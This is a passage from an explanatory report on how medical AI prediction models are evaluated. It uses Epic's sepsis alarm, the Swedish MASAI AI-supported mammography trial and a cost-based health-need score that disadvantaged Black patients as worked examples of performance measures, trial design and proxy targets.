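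After the 2024 study, a spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had used the same model with different workflows and reported benefits for patients. Some evidence supports this. ContagionLive described a randomised study of 598 emergency patients in which the alerts sped up antibiotic treatment. Another hospital compared deaths before and after it switched the alarm on, and found that patients with sepsis had 44% lower odds of dying afterwards. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) consider that comparison highly prone to bias. If an alarm leads staff to diagnose milder cases, the death rate among diagnosed patients falls even if no more patients survive.

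Epic released a second version of the model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees and is designed to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3. Each hospital can retrain it on data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 were still using the original.

The new version ranks patients much better than the old one. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. When they counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new version's AUROC was slightly lower, at 0.80 to 0.90.

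False alarms remained common. With the threshold at each site set to catch 60% of cases, precision ranged from 13% to 26%. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital can't safely copy another hospital's setting. To catch one case of sepsis in the following 12 hours, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts.

The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues disregarded scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, and excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that time. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan, so the alarm caught only about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

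Staff at these hospitals could see the alerts, which may have made the model look better. Sepsis-3 counts a patient as infected partly because doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt both orders. Sepsis rates did not rise after the switch, so the effect was probably small. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the model for 198,494 encounters without showing staff the alerts at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the Boston area.

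The AUROC was 0.89 using Sepsis-3, 0.94 using the criteria behind US hospital quality reports and 0.85 using a public-health surveillance definition. The mix of patients affected the AUROC even more than the definition of sepsis did. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and most of those patients were easy to tell apart from people with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 was only 0.75. In the timing check, dropping scores from after the first blood culture or antibiotic order made no difference under Sepsis-3, but dropping those from after the first lactate order also lowered the AUROC to 0.75.

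Results also depend on whether researchers score patients or individual predictions. Most studies take each patient's highest score, as if the alarm made one prediction per stay. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, used both methods on 31,951 stays at three hospitals:

| Method | AUROC | False alerts per true alert |
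|---|---|---|
| Highest score per patient | 0.86 | 6 |
| Every hourly prediction | 0.62 | 24 |

When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting the alarm for eight hours after each alert, as many hospitals do to spare their staff, the AUROC for hourly predictions fell to 0.53. Muting meant that an early false alarm could block a later alert that mattered. They tested the standard model without local retraining, which may be one reason their hourly result was so poor. Studies by Wong and colleagues and by Dutta and colleagues also scored individual predictions, but used retrained versions of the model. Their AUROCs were between about 0.75 and 0.86 for sepsis within the next 4 to 12 hours.

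### A core set of measures

With so many figures for one alarm, a hospital needs to know which to ask for. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, reviewed 32 measures for models that estimate the probability of a medical condition or event. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the final version as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025). The measures fall into five domains: discrimination (how well a model ranks patients), calibration, overall closeness of the probabilities to the outcomes, classification at a chosen threshold, and clinical utility. Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting four items:

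- AUROC, for discrimination.
- A calibration plot, which compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies across the whole range.
- A measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit, with a decision curve that shows it over a range of thresholds.
- A plot of the predicted probabilities, drawn separately for patients who had the condition and those who did not.

They judged every measure by two criteria. A measure should be "proper", meaning a model giving the correct probabilities can't, on average, score worse than one giving incorrect ones. It should also either describe statistical performance alone or account explicitly for the consequences of errors. Seventeen measures met both criteria, fourteen met one, and only F1 met neither.

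Their main example shows why the first criterion matters. The ADNEX model estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often recommend advanced surgery when that probability is 10% or more, which implies that operating on a cancer does nine times as much good as an unnecessary operation does harm. In a test on 894 women, ADNEX ranked patients well, with an AUROC of 0.91, but 23% more of them had cancer than it predicted. Correcting the probabilities improved calibration but worsened accuracy and F1. The correction raised many of the estimates, so more women crossed the 10% line. More cancers were found, but there were also more unnecessary operations, and accuracy counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation as equal errors.

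F1 also ignores true negatives, although sparing healthy patients from treatment is a large part of a medical model's value, and it changes if someone swaps the labels "ill" and "healthy". The area under the precision-recall curve, which many researchers prefer for rare conditions, ignores true negatives too. It is usually lower than AUROC when a condition is rare, but the two measure different things, so Van Calster and colleagues reject the inference that AUROC must overstate performance.

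They also object to fixed minimums such as "at least 90% sensitivity", because two hospitals could need very different decision thresholds to meet the same minimum, which would imply different views of how bad a missed case is. The same objection applies to the minimum recall that a melanoma app's maker might set under the AI Act. A report may still include sensitivity and precision, but only alongside the four core items.

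Keeping AUROC is the most debatable choice, because it showed so little about false alarms in the sepsis studies. Van Calster and colleagues accept that no AUROC is high enough to prove a model useful, and they use net benefit to judge usefulness instead.

### Working out net benefit

Net benefit starts from a judgement about treatment. Let *t* be the threshold probability, the risk at which a doctor is undecided between acting and not acting. Let *B* be the benefit of acting on a patient who has sepsis and *H* the harm of acting on one who does not. At a risk of exactly *t*, the expected benefit and harm are equal:

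*t* × *B* = (1 − *t*) × *H*, so *H* ÷ *B* = *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

Across *N* patients, the alarm produces a total benefit of TP × *B* and a total harm of FP × *H*, where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives. Subtracting one from the other, then dividing by *N* and *B*, gives:

net benefit = TP/*N* − (FP/*N*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The result is in units of true positives per patient. A doctor who would act at a 10% risk accepts nine false alarms for each septic patient found, so each false alarm counts for a ninth of a true positive. At that threshold, the 2021 Michigan figures give:

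843/38,455 − (6,128/38,455) × (0.10/0.90) = 0.0219 − 0.0177 = 0.0042

The alarm was therefore worth as much as finding about four septic patients per 1,000 stays with no false alarms. It should be compared with two policies that need no software, checking everyone and checking nobody. A full decision curve would vary the alarm's setting with *t*, but in this table it stays at Michigan's score of 6. All values are per 1,000 stays.

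| Threshold *t* | False alarms accepted per septic patient | Use the alarm | Check everyone | Check nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 13.5 | 17.2 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | 4.2 | −37.4 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | −17.9 | −167.0 | 0 |

The alarm is the best option only in the middle row. It is better than checking nobody when *t* is below its precision of 12.1%, and better than checking everyone when *t* is above 5.4%, the share of unflagged patients who had sepsis. So it suited hospitals willing to accept between about 7 and 17 false alarms per septic patient.

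Whether a hospital falls in that range depends on what staff do when the alarm sounds. If a nurse spends two minutes at the bedside, 19 false alarms may be acceptable, and checking every patient would be even better if there were enough nurses. But even four false alarms may be too many if staff respond by giving strong antibiotics right away.

The calculation also counts all 843 septic patients as benefits of the alarm, including the 660 whom doctors had treated on time. If only the 183 treated late count as benefits, and alerts for the 660 count as neither good nor bad, the net benefit at 10% drops from 4.2 to −12.9 per 1,000 stays. The alarm would then be worth having only for a hospital that accepted more than 33 false alarms for each of those 183 patients.

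A similar limit applies to the revised model. At the setting that catches 60% of cases, its precision at Michigan is 13%, so using it is better than checking nobody only when *t* is below 13%. At the site with the highest precision, *t* must be below 26%. Dutta and colleagues drew a full decision curve for their own hospitals and also found a net benefit only at low thresholds, where false alarms matter little.

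### Good scores and worse outcomes

All four core items describe how predictions relate to outcomes, so they can't show whether using the predictions improved those outcomes. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023; published in *Patterns* in 2025) proves that a model can harm patients while its AUROC stays the same or rises.

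In their example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to people with terminal cancer. The treatment has unpleasant side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for the patients whom a model expects to live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients who were benefiting from it.

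Suppose there are 100 patients with each type of tumour, and radiotherapy extends life only for those with fast-growing ones. With invented survival figures, the results look like this:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing: alive after six months | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Fast-growing: alive after six months | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| AUROC for predicting survival | 0.60 | 0.71 |

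Under the new policy, twenty more people die within six months, but the AUROC goes up. When a model sorts patients into two groups, its AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity (the share of patients without the outcome whom the model classifies correctly). At first, 60 of the 100 survivors had slow-growing tumours and 60 of the 100 patients who died had fast-growing ones, for an average of 0.60. Under the new policy, the shares are 60 of 80 and 80 of 120, which average 0.71. The AUROC rises because the hospital has widened the gap in survival between the two groups.

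A calibration plot would show that something had changed, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has changed no outcomes, so it has neither helped nor harmed patients. Poor calibration after deployment can therefore indicate either harm or benefit, since a model that saves lives also makes its own predictions wrong. Updating the model, the usual remedy, could make matters worse. If the hospital lowered the predicted survival for fast-growing tumours to 20%, the plot would look perfect again, but those patients would still go without treatment.

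The reverse can happen with a sepsis alarm. If staff act on it and prevent organ failure, those patients count as false alarms and the AUROC falls. A hospital might then switch off an alarm that was working. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest considering this effect when reading results such as Michigan's from 2021. The effect is unlikely to explain that result, because the 2021 study left out stays in which the alarm could have alerted staff.

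The proof covers a simple case, with two groups of patients and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. In simulations of this case, some models harmed patients while their AUROCs rose, even with ordinary treatment effects, so the problem doesn't depend on extreme assumptions. Comparing patients' outcomes before and after launch would help detect such harm, but other changes in the hospital can distort the comparison. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a trial that randomly gives the model to some clinicians and not others, then compares the outcomes of the two groups' patients.

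## The Swedish trial of AI in breast screening

Researchers at Lund University in Sweden have run a randomised trial of AI in breast screening, called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Before it began, they chose its main measure and the result that would count as success. Between April 2021 and December 2022, about 106,000 women joined the trial when they came for a routine mammogram, an X-ray of the breast.

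For half of the women, two radiologists read each examination, as European guidelines recommend. For the other half, a program called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 or higher the program also marked suspicious spots on the image. A radiologist always decided whether to recall a woman for further tests.

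Software assigned each woman to a group at random after her X-ray, so neither she nor the person taking it knew which group she was in. The radiologists did know, and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read. The trial's interim report, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), shows that the scores separated the women well by risk of cancer. One in 14 examinations with a score of 10 led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about one in 5,000 of those scoring 1 to 7.

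### What the researchers fixed in advance

The trial's registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), first appeared three days before recruitment started. It gives the interval-cancer rate as the main measure. An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The trial would succeed if this rate was no more than 20% higher with AI than without it.

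Most women in the AI group had only one radiologist read their images, so the new method might have missed more cancers. The researchers therefore planned a safety check, but it came late, after 80,000 women, four-fifths of the planned number, had had their mammograms. At that point they could halt the trial if AI-supported screening found only 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with about 5 in the existing programme. Until then, they used the recall rate as a leading indicator, since a drop below the usual 2.1% could have meant that cancers were being missed.

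At the safety check, the AI group had 6.1 detected cancers per 1,000 women and the control group had 5.1. Radiologists had done 44.3% fewer readings in the AI group. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported detection and workload for all the women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the main result in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

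| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms (recalled, no cancer found) | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positive rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

### More cancers found, and overdiagnosis

The workload figure is the easiest to interpret, although it measures readings rather than hours. Lång and colleagues did not time the radiologists, but assumed a rate of 50 examinations an hour and estimated that the reduction up to the interim check equalled 4.6 months of one radiologist's work. The false alarms are also easy to interpret, because each one is a woman who had further tests and did not have cancer. The two groups had almost the same number.

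The 76 extra cancers found at screening are harder to interpret. Some may be overdiagnosed, meaning that they would never have caused trouble in the woman's lifetime. She is then treated without benefit, but the detection still counts as a success for the screening programme. The concern is greatest for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and may never do so. After the interim report, the screening specialist Stephen Duffy said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to interim safety analysis of randomised trial on AI-supported mammography screening* that a breakdown by grade and biological subtype would help show how serious the problem was.

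Hernström and colleagues later reported that 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive and 23 were in situ. About half of the extra in-situ cancers were high-grade, the kind more likely to become invasive, and the number of lowest-grade ones did not increase. Of the extra invasive cancers, 21 were of the more aggressive subtypes. Lång made the same point to Healthcare in Europe, in *Trial results surpass expectations*. An expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* thought the extra cancers suggested a real benefit, because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

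That evidence is encouraging but does not rule out overdiagnosis, since harmless tumours also tend to be small and confined to the breast. ScienceBlog's *AI Catches More Breast Cancers and Cuts Radiologist Workload by Nearly Half* reports that AI-supported screening found more in-situ cancers and more of the slower-growing "luminal A" invasive cancers, with no matching fall in interval cancers of either type.

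Doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group, counting both screening and interval cancers. The groups were random and nearly equal in size, so they should have contained about the same number of cancers, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 65. Most of the extra cancers must therefore be ones that would have been diagnosed later, or never, in the control group. If AI only found them sooner, the control group should catch up in later screening rounds, but MASAI covered a single round.

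Overdiagnosis can also raise sensitivity, which here is the share of all screening and interval cancers that screening found. If the AI group had recorded 93 interval cancers, as many as the control group, its sensitivity would still have been 338 ÷ 431, or 78%. About 70% of the improvement in sensitivity therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, and would remain even if every extra cancer found were harmless.

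### Interval cancers and deaths

In a clinical trial, a surrogate endpoint is a proxy for the outcome that matters to patients, which in breast screening is mainly death from breast cancer. Cancers found at screening and interval cancers are both surrogates, but interval cancers are closer to that outcome. They usually have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening, and overdiagnosis at screening does not reduce their number.

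Counting interval cancers requires two years of follow-up for each woman. The count is also an imperfect measure of what radiologists missed. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which only about 20% to 30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. Many of the others were not visible at the time or grew afterwards, so a substantial number would occur even if every mammogram were read perfectly.

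Better detection does not always lead to fewer interval cancers. Digital breast tomosynthesis, a form of three-dimensional mammography, finds more cancers than ordinary mammography, but Lång and colleagues considered the evidence that it reduces interval cancers unconvincing. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, a Norwegian study, compared two versions of Transpara on past examinations and found a similar pattern. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% with the older version. For interval cancers, the share was 44.5%, compared with 45.0% before. A buyer who looked only at the results for cancers found at screening would expect an improvement that the interval cancer results do not support.

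Deaths would be the most convincing measure, but they are rarer still and can come many years after a missed cancer. A trial that measures them may need to be very large. In the AgeX trial of additional screening, the University of Oxford randomised 2.8 million younger women between 2009 and 2020.

### What non-inferiority means

A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a set margin, whereas most trials test whether it is better. This design makes sense when the new method has some other advantage, which in MASAI was the lower workload. Lång and colleagues explain that they set the 20% margin by considering workload and interval cancers together, which is a value judgement. At the control group's rate of 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, the margin allows about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women in exchange for far fewer readings.

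The AI group's rate was 1.55 per 1,000, 12% lower than the control group's (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Because the whole interval lies below 1.20, Gommers and colleagues could conclude that AI-supported reading was non-inferior, but they could not conclude that it reduced interval cancers, since the interval includes 1 (no difference). The results are compatible with anything from about 62 fewer interval cancers per 100,000 women to 32 more.

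The trial passed narrowly. By the standard formula for a ratio of two rates, two more interval cancers in the AI group (84 instead of 82) would have put the upper limit at 1.21, just over the margin.

The trial was also unlikely to pass its non-inferiority test unless AI did better than the control group. Statistical power is the probability that a trial will demonstrate an effect if the effect is real. Lång and colleagues expected a sample of 100,000 women to give the trial at least 80% power to show non-inferiority. At the rates the trial recorded, it would have had that much power only if AI truly prevented more than a fifth of interval cancers. If AI made no difference, a trial of this size would pass only about one time in four.

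Some reports omitted these qualifications. *MASAI RCT* (2026), from Transpara's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, has "12% reduction in interval cancer rate" in its headline. Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI and Interval Breast Cancer*, wrote of "significant decreases", although the difference had a p-value of 0.41. If AI had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 41% of the time.

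The AI group had 43 aggressive interval cancers (not luminal A), 27% fewer than the 59 in the control group. Gommers and colleagues present this difference only as a description. A 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.49 to 1.08, so chance could explain it too.

### How many women a 12% difference would take

Suppose that AI really does lower the interval-cancer rate by 12%. The number of women needed to demonstrate this depends on *p*₁, the rate without AI, and *p*₂, the rate with it:

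women per group ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The factor 7.85 corresponds to 80% power and the usual 5% significance level. With *p*₁ = 0.00176 and *p*₂ = 0.001549, the formula gives about 580,000 women per group, or 1.16 million in total, which is eleven times the size of MASAI.

Interval cancers were too uncommon for MASAI to reliably detect a modest reduction. The two groups differed by 11 cases, while chance alone typically shifts the difference between two such counts by about 13. The trial had only about a 14% chance of detecting a true reduction of 12%, and the true reduction would have had to be about 37% for it to have 80% power. The lack of a significant difference is therefore poor evidence that AI has no benefit. The trial could show a difference in cancers found at screening because they were about three times as common as interval cancers and the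 gap between the groups was larger, at 29%.

The rarer an outcome is, the more women a trial needs to detect a given percentage reduction in it. An outcome a tenth as common as interval cancer would require about ten times as many women. Some harms, such as deaths in robotaxi crashes, are too rare for any practical trial.

A larger breast screening trial in Britain has begun recruiting, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) gives its planned size as nearly 700,000 women over three years. If the trial had two equal groups and Sweden's rate of interval cancers, it could detect a reduction of about 15% in that rate.

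### Objections and replies

Lång and colleagues say MASAI's main limitation is that it took place in one country, with a single centre reading all the images. In the trial's favour, it excluded no one who was eligible for screening, and only 0.2% of women had opted out by the interim check. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that cancer detection also rose with AI in other countries, from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 women in Denmark and from 5.7 to 6.7 in Germany. These figures did not come from randomised trials and do not show what happened to interval cancers.

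*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled the prospective trials, combining MASAI with Swedish and Korean studies, and found a detection ratio of 1.13. The interval ran from 0.83 to 1.55, so the pooled result doesn't show whether AI raises or lowers detection. The review advises against using this number because the three trials addressed different questions.

The readers were also unusually experienced. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had worked in breast imaging for more than five years, and only those with more than two years' experience could read images alone in the AI group. Lång and colleagues reply that this rule excluded just one radiologist, so it probably had little effect on the comparison between the groups. That is a good answer to the concern about bias, but it doesn't show how well the method works with less experienced readers, as they acknowledge.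 They also warn that radiologists could come to rely too heavily on the software.

Another objection is that the trial tested one version of one product on one type of X-ray machine. Lång and colleagues expect differences in software and machines to matter less than differences between radiologists. A British test of Google's system suggests that they can still matter. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that images from the test's 12 sites differed enough from earlier data that the decision threshold needed recalibrating. To deal with software updates, the Swedish researchers plan to store the trial's mammograms and run new versions on them. This will show how the scores change, but not how radiologists would respond to them.

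In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez adds that the trial recorded no data on ethnicity and did not assess long-term outcomes. Lång agrees that later screening rounds need to be studied and calls for continuous monitoring wherever programmes introduce AI.

Many Swedish regions already use the AI, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. They will find it hard to monitor interval cancers, the trial's main measure. A region that screens 50,000 women a year can expect about 88 interval cancers from each year's screening. A 20% rise would add about 18, which is roughly the most that chance alone would ordinarily add, and the region would not have the full count until two years later. Recall and detection rates are available much sooner, so regions will have to rely on them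 for early warning, even though they are less closely tied to harm.

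## A health-need score that predicted cost

A proxy can mislead even when nobody tries to manipulate it. Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and more appointments with a primary care doctor. The help is expensive and places are limited, so they use software to find the patients who need it most. One widely used score ranked patients by how much their care was likely to cost. It predicted cost well, but Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

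*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) uncovered the problem. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified the product as Impact Pro, which UnitedHealth Group's Optum division sells to hospitals. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply commercial tools of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

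The quantity a model learns to predict is called its target, or label. Health systems wanted to know who would need the most care, but no dataset records need directly. Insurance claims record spending for every insured patient, and sick people usually cost more than healthy ones. The developer therefore used each patient's total medical spending over a year as the score's target.

### Equal scores, unequal health

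Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The score used the previous year's claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for its programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

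The researchers had access to the score's inputs, its target and the patients' later outcomes, which outsiders rarely have for a commercial product. They compared patients with the same score by counting their active chronic conditions. At the score's 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions, 26% more than the average of 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with equal scores. Using earlier clinical research, Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the difference in diabetes severity alone implied a difference of about 30% in death rates.

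The researchers then simulated a correction. They compared a white patient above the cut-off with a Black patient below it and swapped the two if the white patient had fewer chronic conditions, repeating this until the next pair was equally ill. The share of patients above the 97th percentile who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The simulation used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which nobody can know in advance, and it moved places only from white patients to Black patients. Its result of 46.5% therefore should not be read as the share that a better score would select. When the researchers trained new models, the changes were smaller.

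### Accurate about the wrong quantity

The same patients look very different when the comparison is with spending, the score's own target:

| Patients with the same score | Black patients | White patients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 | 3% |
| Yearly spending, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 | 4% |
| Chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 | 26% |

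A developer who tested the score only against spending would have found it well calibrated for both groups. The EU AI Act requires accuracy figures for each group, but these would also look good if the provider measured accuracy against spending. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026), a paper on how AI predictions should inform decisions, makes the general point that predicting a recorded target well does not show that the target is the right one.

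The two comparisons give different results because care for Black patients cost less than care for equally sick White patients. The average difference was $1,801 a year among patients with the same number of chronic conditions and $1,144 among patients with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which suggests that some received treatment only after their illness had become serious.

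Insured patients can still face barriers to care. Obermeyer and colleagues point to distance, transport, and the demands of work and childcare, which affect poorer patients more. They also cite evidence of discrimination by doctors and of Black patients' mistrust of the health system. In one randomised trial, Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when their doctor was Black.

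Care for Black patients cost more on average than care for white patients ($8,442 a year compared with $7,540) because they had more chronic conditions (1.9 compared with 1.2). Average spending therefore would not have revealed the shortfall, which appears only in a comparison of equally ill patients.

A perfect prediction of spending can still be unfair. In an invented example, Ann and Ben each have four chronic conditions. Ann lives near a clinic and can take time off work, so her care costs $2,500 per condition. Ben has a long bus journey and misses some appointments, so his care costs $2,000 per condition. The programme admits anyone whose predicted spending is at least $10,000, so it admits Ann, at $10,000, but not Ben, at $8,000.

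| | Chronic conditions | Predicted spending | Actual spending | Gets a place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | $10,000 | $10,000 | Yes |
| Ben | 4 | $8,000 | $8,000 | No |
| Ben, after a fifth condition | 5 | $10,000 | $10,000 | Yes |

Ben has to become sicker than Ann to qualify. Once he does, they have the same score and the same spending, so someone checking the score against spending would find no error. Someone checking it against illness would see that Ben has one more condition than Ann.

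Removing race from the inputs does not solve this, since the real score never used race. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for health organisations, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) advise developers to focus on the target instead. They add that race can be a useful input if the target is sound, because it may help the model predict need more accurately.

### Changing the target

Obermeyer and Powers's team trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target. One predicted total cost, another avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. For each model, the researchers calculated what share of the hospital's total spending, avoidable spending and active chronic conditions the highest-scoring 3% of patients accounted for.

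| Target | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the score to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. That group then accounted for 41% more of the illness and 27% less of the spending. Its share of avoidable costs hardly changed, so a hospital that mainly wanted to prevent emergencies would have lost very little by predicting illness instead of total cost.

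The doctors who reviewed patients for the programme corrected only a small part of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had drawn the same number at random from each score level. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The researchers then contacted the developer, which repeated their analysis on national data covering 3,695,943 insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the developer tried a new target that combined predictions of health and cost, without changing the rest of the model. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

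That result shows a developer can greatly reduce this kind of bias without new modelling techniques. But some improvement on a count of illnesses was likely because the new target included health. The 84% figure describes how the model ranked patients, so a hospital would still need to follow patients over time to learn whether the new ranking improved their care.

### Every target is a proxy

Health systems were using the score to decide who needed help, and predicted spending is a poor basis for that decision when some patients have trouble getting care. UnitedHealth replied to the study that its model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", as the Star Tribune reported. This is true, and cost is the right target for some purposes, such as deciding how much money an insurer should hold in reserve. Obermeyer and Powers's team also considered cost a reasonable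 choice for care programmes, which partly aim to save money. The Society of Actuaries too judged the accuracy of the ten most widely used scores by how well they predicted cost.

A more difficult objection is that the number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. Patients have to see a doctor to get a diagnosis, so poor access to care can lower the number of recorded conditions as well as the amount spent on care. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that even blood pressure readings exist only for patients who turn up. The original study probably understated the gap in health for this reason. If Black patients' illnesses more often went undiagnosed, the true gap was larger than the reported 4.8 conditions to 3.8.

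The flaw becomes more serious when recorded diagnoses are the target. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) compared two models for choosing whom to test for undiagnosed diabetes, one trained on recorded diagnoses and the other on measured blood values. Each selected 10% of the participants for testing. Among non-white participants, the model trained on recorded diagnoses found 32% of the undiagnosed cases, while the one trained on blood values found 89%. Among white participants, the share found did not differ between the models.

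The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the second model selected 74% of non-white participants for testing, up from 26%. Testing a random 74% would have found about 74% of that group's cases. The better target therefore helped mostly by moving tests to a group in which undiagnosed diabetes was more common (2.6% of non-white participants, compared with 0.7% of white participants). The model was still not very good at identifying which people in that group had the disease.

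### Comparing a proxy with an independent measure

No target is perfect, but an organisation can find out which ones are worse. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues recommend a procedure that works for most scores used to share out scarce help:

1. Write down the decision that the score informs and the quantity that should guide it. Then find out exactly which quantity the model predicts.
2. Sort people by score into bands, such as tenths.
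3. In each band, calculate the average of an independent measure of the goal, separately for each group of people.
4. Compare the groups near the cut-off, where the score determines who gets help.
5. Repeat the comparison with several other measures.

If people with the same score differ by group on the independent measure, the groups face different standards. The measure can be imperfect, but it should not share the proxy's main weakness. Hospital bills would be a poor check on predicted spending because limited access to care lowers both. Blood tests have different weaknesses from bills, and agreement between blood tests and diagnoses is more convincing than either alone.

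The right comparison also depends on the decision. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues describe a hospital whose emergency department ranked arriving patients partly by how many resources they were likely to use. Emergency doctors and nurses listed the dangerous conditions they would least want to miss, and researchers used diagnoses, test results and outcomes in patients' records to identify them. The ranking caught these conditions much more often in white patients than in Black patients. A quick first assessment uses few resources, so sensitivity mattered most. In a care programme with limited places, admitting someone who does not need help shuts out someone who does, so false positives matter as well as missed cases.

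*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional test of construct validity would have approved cost as a measure of health need. That is plausible if the test checks only whether cost is reliably recorded and rises with illness across all patients. Cost would have failed a test that compared it with illness separately for Black and white patients.

Such a comparison needs little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) applied AEquity, a bias-detection method, to the same three targets and reported that a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, was enough to identify the least biased target. A developer could therefore compare targets before building the full model.

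### Cost-based scores since 2019

Cost-based scores remained common after the study. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) describes risk scores for care programmes as often designed to predict spending. California's Department of Health Care Services (DHCS) wrote in its *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document* (2025) that most traditional risk models often focus on past cost and use of care. Both sources describe risk scores in general terms and do not count the scores in use.

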